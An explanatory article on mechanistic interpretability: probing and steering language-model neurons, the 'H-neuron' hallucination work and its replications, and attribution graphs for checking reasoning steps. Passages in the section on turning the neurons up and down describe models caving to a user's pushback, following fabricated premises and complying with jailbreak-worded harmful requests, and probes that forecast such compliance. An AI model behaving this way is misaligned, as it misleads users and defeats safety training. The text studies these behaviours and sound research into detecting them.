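# Reading and changing subnetworks inside language models to steer them or forecast their output

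## What a subnetwork is, and what reading or changing one involves

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For every token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record or overwrite while the model runs. The field that does this is mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of the practical interest is in subnetworks, which are small sets of a model's parts that someone has tied to a particular behaviour, such as inventing facts or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

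One use for a subnetwork is correction. If a few parts promote a bad habit, turning them down should weaken it without retraining, ideally leaving other behavior unchanged. The other use is early warning, which lets an operator stop, retry, check the answer or pass the question to a stronger model before paying for the full output. This is useful for reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, note that these models often use far more tokens than models that answer directly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used internal activity to decide which of several models should get each question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

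### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum. For the last token of the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the hidden state, $h$, and every layer adds something to it. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

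Each layer adds to $h$ twice, starting with its attention heads. A head takes a weighted average over the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, multiplies it by a matrix of its own, and adds the result to $h$. That is how information about "Australia" gets to the position of "is". Alpaca-7B has 1,024 heads. Next comes the feed-forward block, a large bank of neurons. Neuron $u$ has a vector of input weights $k_u$ and an output direction $w_u$, and its activation is

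$$a_u = g(h \cdot k_u)$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). The block adds $\sum_u a_u w_u$ to the hidden state. A neuron with a large activation therefore pushes $h$ a long way in one fixed direction, and a neuron at zero does nothing. Many recent models compute the activation as a product of two such terms, but each neuron still has one activation and one output direction.

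After the last layer, another matrix converts $h$ into a score $s_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Heads and neurons can affect one another across layers and positions only through the hidden state $h$, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. A reading of $h$ at layer 20 therefore mixes the contributions of every earlier component, and a change to $h$ there can affect every later one. For the same reason, a classifier trained on the whole hidden state has not isolated a subnetwork, however well it predicts.

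Heads and neurons come with the architecture, and nothing guarantees that they are the right units. Most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to separate them again. It converts $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b)$, where ReLU sets negatives to zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat{h} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b'$. Training minimises

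$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The second term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a sparse feature, a direction in the hidden state that few inputs activate and that a person can often label. Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements in which the error in the autoencoder's copy is 1 to 15% of the variance. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates a step of the model's computation instead of copying a single state.

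Researchers can also divide up the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to one direction in the input and adds to the output along one direction.

### Four ways to change a part

The mildest intervention multiplies an activation by a constant, $a \to \alpha a$. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scales neurons associated with hallucination this way, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. Setting $\alpha = 0$ clamps the unit to zero, the simplest form of ablation. Some researchers substitute the unit's average activation instead, because the unit may rarely produce zero, and unnatural activations can make the model behave abnormally for reasons unrelated to the part under study. A third operation adds a direction to the hidden state, $h \to h + \alpha v$, rather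 than targeting individual units. These three operations count as steering because they act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. A fourth changes the weights, $W \to W + \Delta W$, and persists until someone reverses it.

A toy model shows how these compare. Its hidden state has two numbers, which serve directly as the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra", the only two tokens in its vocabulary. Neuron A has input weights (1, 1) and output direction (1, 0). Neuron B has input weights (0, 1) and output direction (0, 1). The prompt about Australia's capital reaches the feed-forward block as $h = (1, 1)$. Neuron A's activation is 2 and neuron B's is 1, so the block outputs (1, 1) + 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (3, 2), and the model wrongly favours Sydney, with probability 0.73. A second prompt, about Australia's largest city, reaches the block as (2, 0), and the model correctly favours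 Sydney.

| Change | Hidden state after the block, capital prompt | Probability of "Canberra", capital prompt | Probability of "Sydney", largest-city prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Halve neuron A | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Clamp neuron A to zero | (1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Triple neuron B | (3, 4) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Add (−1, 1) after the block | (2, 3) | 0.73 | 0.88 |

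The three changes correct the first answer by the same amount. They differ on the second prompt, where the fall from 0.98 to 0.88 is an off-target effect, meaning an unintended change elsewhere. Tripling neuron B has no off-target effect here because B is inactive on that prompt, so its activation stays at zero. The added direction, by contrast, shifts every input equally. A weight edit that sets A's output direction to (0, 0) would make the results in the clamped row permanent.

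*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* finds the direction $v$ in a real model with very little compute. It runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference at one layer. A "weddings" vector built in this way made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it. The love-minus-hate vector was less effective on hostile forum posts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced measured toxicity only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 19.3 to 48.0. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, learn their directions from labelled prompts and add one at every layer and every token. Both methods act on the whole hidden state, and neither paper claims to have found a small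 part responsible for the behaviour.

The line between steering and weight editing is thinner than it looks. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, work with the matrix $W$ that carries the heads' combined output $o$ into the hidden state. A rank-one edit to it gives

$$(W + b a^\top)o = Wo + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

which is the old result plus a direction $b$, added with a strength that depends on the input. In other words, the edit is a steering vector that adjusts its own dose.

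### Probes and AUROC

To read a model, researchers usually fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations $h$ and predicts a label such as "this answer will be wrong". A linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on examples they held back.

Testing a probe on held-out data matters because a hidden state often contains more numbers than the dataset has examples, which lets the probe fit noise. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a 2026 paper, uses 444 programming tasks and 2,560 numbers per task, enough to fit pure noise. On held-out tasks, its probe predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. That score should be compared with the 0.657 achieved by a predictor that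 used only prompt length, since some of the probe's performance is possible without reading the model's internals.

The probe in that experiment used the whole hidden state. A probe can also pick out a subnetwork if training penalises its non-zero weights so that most inputs drop out. Gao and colleagues start with all of a model's feed-forward neurons and keep fewer than one in a thousand.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) gives this interpretation for medical tests. Suppose a probe assigns scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three wrong answers, which are the positive cases here, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two right answers. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs,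 so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The measure does not depend on a particular threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but less informative about how well a probe works in practice. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a threshold catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 40 wrong ones and 190 right ones, so more than 80% of the flags are false alarms.

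### When to take the reading

The earliest useful time to read a model is after it has processed the prompt and before it generates any output. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reads models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at this point to predict whether the coming answer will be correct. Reading this early takes the least computation because the model has not yet generated any tokens. However, models usually sample their output at random, and a reading taken before sampling cannot predict the random choices.

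A reading at the first output token picks up the beginning of that draw. How much this adds is uncertain, but Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give a suggestive example in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They took two responses by one model to the same harmful request and repeatedly resampled the rest of each. When the first sentence began with "Okay", the model complied 70% of the time, and when it began with "Alright", 40%. With only ten continuations per point, the difference is seven against four, so the example is little more than an illustration.

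Early stopping relies on readings taken part-way through the reasoning. The operator cuts the reasoning short, inserts the marker that ends it, and has the model answer from what it has so far. Nguyen and colleagues point out that checking the hidden state takes relatively little extra computation, because the model has already produced it, whereas asking for a trial answer at each checkpoint can use thousands of tokens. According to *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), stopping on a probe's signal saved up to 500 to 900 tokens per query, in many settings with a loss of 1 to 5% in accuracy. The trade-off is sometimes worse. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems saved 35% of the reasoning tokens on a set of science questions, but only 6% on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

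A high probe score part-way through a response is hard to interpret if the model may already have stated its answer, because the probe may be picking up that statement. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) guards against this by taking its reading 48 tokens into the reasoning and testing only on responses that have not stated an answer by then.

Gao and colleagues take their readings after the model has finished its answer, the latest possible point, on the tokens that contain the factual claim. Readings this late can detect a bad answer and flag it for review, but they can't forecast the output or save the computation needed to generate it.

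A probe that detects a behaviour well in finished text may not predict it well beforehand, so forecasting has to be tested separately. Kortukov and colleagues trained one set of probes on activations from final answers and another on activations from every sentence of the response, including the reasoning, then tested how well each set predicted what the model would eventually do. The probes trained on every sentence identified the likelier behaviour with 64 to 91% accuracy across four models and six behaviours. Those trained on final answers did significantly worse, although the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning.

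### Prediction, control and location

Researchers who report a subnetwork for some behaviour may mean that the subnetwork predicts the behaviour, that changing it changes the behaviour, or that the behaviour is located in it, meaning that the behaviour depends on it more than on other parts of the model. Researchers easily move from one of these claims to another in their papers, but each claim needs its own evidence.

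A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Networks encode plenty of information that they never use. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the data. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses a further risk with more powerful probes, which may learn to compute something that the network doesn't use.

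Showing that a subnetwork controls a model's output requires intervening on it. A positive result is fairly convincing evidence of control. A negative result is weaker evidence against it, because later components sometimes compensate for the ablated part, leaving the output almost unchanged even when that part was important.

Location is by far the hardest of the three to establish. Wang and Veitch found that 16 heads in Alpaca-7B seemed to be the right place to steer truthfulness only because a crude intervention happened to suit them. They first fitted a probe to each of the model's 1,024 heads and steered the 16 that best separated true from false answers. The model's answers became more truthful, and steering 16 random heads worked far less well ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). They then searched for the best possible edit at each location. At the 16 chosen heads, the optimized edit did about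 as well as the same training applied across all the heads, but it often did just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 single heads and found five where editing that head alone was enough. None of the five had scored well on the probe.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar problem with stored facts. Where a standard tracing method located a fact was unrelated to where edits to that fact succeeded. The toy model has the same problem, since tripling neuron B fixes an error that neuron A causes.

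A claim about location therefore needs a random control, and the comparison is fair only if the intervention is tuned as carefully at the random parts as at the chosen ones. Whether location matters depends on the purpose. To correct a model, it is enough that the intervention controls the behaviour and has tolerable off-target effects. For monitoring, predicting the behaviour from the chosen heads may not be enough. Wang and Veitch observe that changes in completely unrelated places can alter the same behaviour, so a monitor that watches only those heads could miss them.

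## Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Gao and colleagues tried to link hallucination to particular feed-forward neurons. They read these neurons to detect false answers, and turned the same neurons up and down to change the model's behavior. They report that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the work. The detector has held up fairly well on factual questions, but the steering has held up much less well. The claim that these particular neurons matter more than others has the weakest support.

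### Choosing the neurons

The questions come from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues asked the model each question ten times, using random sampling, and kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. A refusal such as "I don't know" did not count as a wrong answer.

The filter removes answers that were wrong only because of random sampling, so the remaining answers should reflect something stable in the model. But it also means that the right and wrong answers come from different questions, and the wrong ones presumably concern more obscure things. A neuron that merely responds to unfamiliar names could therefore be mistaken for a hallucination neuron in this data.

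Gao and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, mark the tokens that contain the factual claim, because most words in an answer carry no fact. In "The capital is Sydney", only "Sydney" can be wrong, and averaging over the whole sentence would dilute the neuron activity on that word. According to their code's documentation, using only the marked tokens gives a more accurate detector than using the whole output, but it requires extra model calls.

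Next they needed a number for how much each neuron does at each token. The activation alone is a poor guide, because a neuron with a large activation and a very short output direction hardly changes the hidden state. They used a ratio, which the literature abbreviates as CETT. With $a_u$ for the neuron's activation and $w_u$ for its output direction, as before, the neuron's contribution is

$$c_u = \frac{\|a_u w_u\|}{\left\|\sum_v a_v w_v\right\|}$$

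or the length of the neuron's own output divided by the length of the whole block's output. In the toy model from the previous section, neuron A adds (2, 0) and neuron B adds (0, 1). The block's output is (2, 1), whose length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Neuron A's contribution is 2/2.24 = 0.89 and neuron B's is 1/2.24 = 0.45.

It is safer to read the ratio as a measure of how active a neuron is compared with its layer than as the fraction of the information flow that the neuron accounts for, which is how Gao and colleagues describe it. The two contributions in the toy model add up to 1.34, and the ratio has no upper limit. If the block had a third neuron with activation 2 and output direction (−1, 0), it would cancel neuron A exactly. The output would be (0, 1), with length 1, and neuron A's contribution would rise to 2 even though its net effect on the hidden state would be zero. The ratio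 also ignores sign, so a neuron scores the same whether it pushes along its output direction or against it.

For each response, they averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. The 2,000 responses give 4,000 rows, with one column per feed-forward neuron (a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model has 348,160). The 1,000 rows from the answer tokens of wrong responses are the positive cases. The other 3,000 are negative: the answer tokens of right responses, and the remaining tokens of both kinds. (An equation in the paper swaps the two answer labels, but the paper's text and code documentation agree on the version given here.) This split is meant to screen out neurons that aren't specific to wrong answers. A neuron that responds to any factual claim will be just as active on right answers, and a neuron that helps with grammar will be active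 on the remaining tokens, so neither should get a positive weight.

The last step fits a linear probe to these rows by minimising

$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \sum_u |\theta_u|$$

where $y_i$ is the label of row $i$, $p_i$ is the probe's estimate that the row is a hallucinated answer, and $\theta_u$ is the weight on neuron $u$. The sum on the left falls as the predictions improve. The sum on the right, known as an L1 penalty, charges for weight at a flat rate $\lambda$, even for the first sliver of it. A neuron that improves the predictions by less than that rate ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

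The number of neurons that remain depends on $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term is meant to exclude neurons that the model needs for other tasks. Because $\lambda$ was chosen partly for good TriviaQA performance after suppression, that performance is not independent evidence that suppression is safe.

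### How well they detect, and what random neurons can do

Gao and colleagues tested the detector on six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. This time they drew one answer per question and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They used new TriviaQA questions, NQ-Open (questions from web searches), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and a set of questions about invented entities. With Gemma-3-27B on TriviaQA, the detector was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for a detector built on the same number of random neurons. Even in the original experiments, the method did not always work. With Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, its accuracy was 43.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

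The neurons that scored 65.2% were not selected for anything, yet they beat guessing by 15 points, compared with 34 for the H-neurons. Information about whether an answer is wrong must therefore be spread widely through the feed-forward layers. Selection adds a substantial 18 points by picking informative neurons out of many that carry some signal. The paper's code documentation is consistent with this. For anyone who only wants a detector, it recommends a different penalty that leaves weight on all the neurons, because accuracy is typically 1 to 3% higher.

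How much a hallucination detector gains from selecting its neurons depends on how many it uses. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ranked the feed-forward neurons of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by how far each neuron's average output differed between true and false answers. When they used as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions (several thousand), random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons (a mean AUROC of 0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral-7B, 0.753 against 0.738 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama-3-8B). They then compared sets of 4 to 256 neurons, drawing the random ones from the same layers as the selected ones. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons did better at every size in every model, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. The advantage was less consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite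 popular misconceptions, where selection never helped in Qwen.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found much the same in three medical models and one general one. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference was gone by about 300. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons from a single layer gave an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.808 for the best selected set and 0.769 for all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The full layer probably does worse because a probe with more inputs has more noise to fit. H-neurons are fewer than one neuron in a thousand, but that can still mean a few hundred in a 4-billion-parameter model, so the H-neuron sets lie in or near the range where selection helps. Gao and colleagues' 18-point margin is therefore compatible with the nearly equal results in larger sets.

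The H-neuron detector reads the answer tokens, so it gives no forecast. Reading the same neurons earlier might not give one either. Vankadaru and colleagues listed the 50 most informative neurons at different token positions. The Jaccard similarity between lists (the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either list) ranged from 0.004 to 0.032, so the lists had almost no neurons in common, although the overall pattern of activity was similar between positions. Derogar Odolou and colleagues read neurons at the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed, but they selected a new set of neurons at that token.

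Gao and colleagues also studied where the neurons come from. They fitted detectors to instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, and applied them unchanged to the base models, which had only learned to continue text. The AUROC was above 0.5 in all six models on three datasets, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. They also compared each neuron's weights before and after instruction tuning. On a scale from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), the H-neurons of Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97, and those of the Gemma and Llama models averaged above 0.58.

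They conclude that H-neurons form during pre-training, when the model is rewarded as much for a fluent falsehood as for a fluent truth. The results suggest that the signal predates instruction tuning. The evidence about the H-neurons in particular is weaker, because the base-model tests compared them with guessing, not with random neurons. Random neurons carry some of the signal in the tuned models and may well do so in the base models too.

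### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues suspected that the H-neurons promote over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety, rather than store false facts. A model that makes up a date would then be doing the same thing as one that gives in to a mistaken objection. To test this, they scaled the H-neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3.

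They first checked that scaling the activation scales the contribution. After scaling, a neuron's contribution is

$$c_u(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\|a_u w_u\|}{\left\|\sum_v a_v w_v + (\alpha-1)\,a_u w_u\right\|} \approx \alpha\, c_u$$

The approximation holds because one neuron among thousands barely changes the sum in the denominator. It fails in the toy model, where halving neuron A lowers its contribution from 0.89 to 0.71 rather than 0.45. The relation is only approximate in a real model too, because the experiment scales the whole set of neurons at once, while the derivation treats one neuron at a time.

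Four tests measured compliance. The first measured how often the model answered questions with a false premise without correcting the premise. The second measured how often its answers to questions about a passage of fabricated information followed the passage. The third measured how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth measured how often it gave harmful replies to harmful requests worded to get around safety training.

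Compliance tended to rise with the factor, as the hypothesis predicts, but the curves varied across models and tests, and some did not rise steadily. Gao and colleagues concede that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough for effective control, and that a usable method would have to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

That second condition matters especially for the fabricated-passage test, because a model that answers from the passage it was given is doing what the user asked. Summarising a contract or answering questions about a report requires the same willingness to rely on the supplied text, so lower compliance on this test could mean the model is less useful. The tests also don't measure how often the model gives a false answer to an ordinary factual question, which is the behaviour the neurons were selected for.

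### Does suppression make answers more accurate?

Three groups have since counted wrong answers directly. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled H-neurons in three models on 200 held-out questions from each of six subjects. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06 points. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the neurons can help detect hallucination but not control it, at least when so few neurons are scaled.

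Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) did find an effect, which they interpreted in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* as confirming that the neurons have causal influence. In Gemma 3 4B, setting nine H-neurons to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. That drop is statistically significant relative to the unmodified model ($p < 0.001$), but suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. The drop from suppressing H-neurons was only one percentage point larger.

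Suppression also lowered accuracy, whereas suppressing neurons that promote hallucination should raise it. Doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, to 49.0%. One possible explanation is compatible with the over-compliance hypothesis. Cavus and colleagues' automatic judge marks refusals as incorrect, so a less compliant model that more often admits ignorance would lose points. Another is that suppression slightly damages the model in general. They did not test other abilities and say that they cannot rule this out. In their second experiment, on MedGemma 4B (a medical version of the same model) with BioASQ questions, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing the random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

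Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons most associated with hallucination in their medical question sets, at the layer where detection worked best. This changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted steering never differed significantly from the controls. Some of those comparisons had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed an effect, but the better-powered ones showed no significant difference either. Making the intervention stronger did not improve the results.

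The original experiments and these retests measured different things, so their results can all be right. Turning H-neurons up may well make a model more willing to go along with the user, but there is no good evidence yet that turning them down makes it more accurate, which is what most people would want from a correction for hallucination.

### Neurons with close substitutes

Part of the problem may be how an L1 penalty distributes weight between similar neurons. Suppose two neurons always make the same contribution, and good predictions require their weights to sum to 2. The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, is 2 whether they are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Now suppose the first neuron's contributions are 1% larger. A weight of 1.98 on that neuron alone gives the same predictions with a smaller penalty than any split, so it gets all the weight and the second neuron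 gets none. In a slightly different sample of questions, the second neuron's contributions might be larger, and the result would be reversed. An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights, is 4 for (2, 0) and only 2 for (1, 1), so it divides the weight between the two neurons.

Neurons selected with an L1 penalty can therefore predict very well even when the selection is partly arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for this arbitrariness and ran them on H-neurons.

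| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate the selected neurons with all the others | More than about 30% have a partner correlated above 0.7 | 19 of 22 have one |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Refit with an L2 penalty and compare the top neurons | Less than 50% in common | 0 to 25% |
| Suppress random neurons from the same layers | An effect like that of the selected neurons | 1.4 points lost, against 2.4 |
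| Repeat the selection on other datasets | Little or no overlap | 4, 1 and 0 neurons in common |

The 22 neurons come from separate selections on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, but most of the results are not close to them. On NQ-Open, none of the four selected neurons was among the top four under the L2 penalty. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same instability when they refitted their probes with different random seeds. The average Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was only 0.467.

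TriviaQA and BioASQ have only four H-neurons in common, but the overlap is not accidental, since two random draws of eight or ten neurons from 348,160 would almost never share even one. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also turned up in MedGemma. It would be an obvious candidate for ablation on its own, which Cavus and colleagues have not done.

A detector can use any neuron from a correlated group, but such groups could be a serious problem for steering. If several neurons push the hidden state the same way, setting one of them to zero leaves the others active, which would explain why suppression has so little effect. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neurons with correlated contributions are active on the same inputs but can still have quite different output directions. Suppressing a whole correlated group would test it, and some researchers already treat groups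 of neurons, or "hallucination parcels", as the natural unit.

### Transfer from one subject to another

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether hallucination detectors trained on one subject work on others. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a detector on each of six subjects and tested it on all six. The mean AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects were the same and 0.563, not far above guessing, when they differed. Every model showed a large drop. The last column of the table below averages the scores of the detectors trained on the other five subjects.

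| Subject | Task | AUROC, trained on the same subject | AUROC, trained on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free-form trivia answers | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Law | Choose one of five legal holdings | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Finance | Label a sentence's sentiment, three options | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science | School questions, four options | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Morality | Judge an action, two options | 0.85 | 0.57 |
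| Code | Decide whether code is vulnerable, two options | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The exception was law and science, where detectors scored 0.70 when transferred in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects require structured inference and that the same neurons are involved when it fails. Some other pairs of subjects scored far below 0.5. In the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that neurons tied to error in one subject are tied to correctness in another.

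Because their tasks have only two possible answers, a probe may learn which answer the model gave instead of whether it was wrong. If a model errs on code mostly by answering "yes" and on moral questions mostly by answering "no", a probe that recognises "yes" will look like an error detector on code and score below 0.5 on morality. The experiment doesn't rule this out. Some results are also very noisy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector trained on trivia did better on moral judgements (0.88) than the one trained on moral judgements (0.81), but that evaluation included only 26 moral judgements.

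Cavus and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Gemma 3 4B. They trained detectors on each of three question-answering datasets, and every detector beat guessing on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on BioASQ | AUROC on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

BioASQ appears to be an easy test, since even the detector trained on trivia does better there than on trivia. Still, the average score across datasets is 0.73, well above Vaddi and Vaddi's 0.563. Cavus and colleagues' detection results can't be compared with the original ones, though they describe theirs as stronger. Their margin is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original margin is the detector's accuracy minus that of random neurons. They do not report how well random neurons detected hallucination in their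 own experiments.

The two papers disagree less than their headline claims suggest, mainly because they define a new domain differently. TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open all require a short fact in free text, so a wrong answer is an invented or misremembered fact. Five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six tasks require the model to pick from a list. Few people would call a wrong sentiment label a hallucination, and there is little reason to expect it to involve the same neurons as a made-up date.

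Vankadaru and colleagues' results support this reading, because all their experiments used medical questions. Detectors trained on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, scored between 0.47 and 0.59 on multiple-choice medical exam questions. Detectors trained on either the expert-labelled or the machine-generated half of PubMedQA and tested on the other half scored between 0.56 and 0.90. The type of question seems to matter a great deal even within one subject, although the two halves of PubMedQA also resemble each other in content.

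The measurements differ as well. Cavus and colleagues used the ratio given earlier. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied the activation by the length of the output direction, $a_u\|w_u\|$, which keeps the sign and does not divide by the layer's total output. If a layer is generally more active on legal text than on trivia, all of Vaddi and Vaddi's scores rise together, and a probe fitted to trivia may wrongly predict errors as a result. It is unclear how much this matters. Vankadaru and colleagues compared the normalised ratio with raw activations and found AUROCs within 0.003 of each other almost everywhere, but they did not test transfer between datasets in that comparison. The labels may matter too. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten, which gives clearer cases than labelling single answers, as Vaddi and Vaddi did.

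An experiment that asked for free-form factual answers in several subjects, using one formula and one labelling rule, would settle the matter, but nobody has published one yet. Other findings hint that the signal is specific to the kind of error. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that the signal for a fabricated reference differs between the fields of the reference, and searches for separate neurons for each field among the 1.77 million in a 64-layer model. Studies of faulty reasoning also describe error signatures that vary with the domain.

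Even a detector that transfers to a new subject needs some labelled examples from that subject before anyone can use it. In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, the detector trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But its threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones did not transfer, so when it sorted the same answers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and on wrong answers) was 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

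## Attribution graphs that flag and repair faulty reasoning steps

The hallucination detectors read each neuron separately and ignore how neurons affect one another. They could therefore miss a reasoning error in which the model has everything it needs but combines it in the wrong order, for example by multiplying before it has finished adding. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) introduce Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. CRV maps which internal parts of the model influence which others at each reasoning step, and uses the shape and strength of that influence to judge whether the step is wrong. It ranks wrong arithmetic steps well above right ones, but errors are so rare in their data that if CRV were set to catch nearly all of them, almost all of its alarms would be false. Zhao and colleagues also corrected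 two wrong answers by changing one sparse feature in each case, but they did not measure how often such repairs work.

### Building a graph for one step

The feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle to tracing influence. A meaningful direction in the hidden state usually passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on later layers depends on everything else in the hidden state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with a transcoder, a wide auxiliary network that imitates the whole block while using few features at a time. It has the same form as the sparse autoencoder described earlier, but it is trained to output what the real block adds to the hidden state. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction, as a neuron does.

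Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of general text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 largest activations at each token, setting the rest to zero.

With transcoders in place of the blocks, the influence of one feature on a later one becomes simple to calculate. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and output direction $w_s$, and a target feature $t$ with input direction $k_t$, the direct influence is

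$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(w_s \cdot k_t)$$

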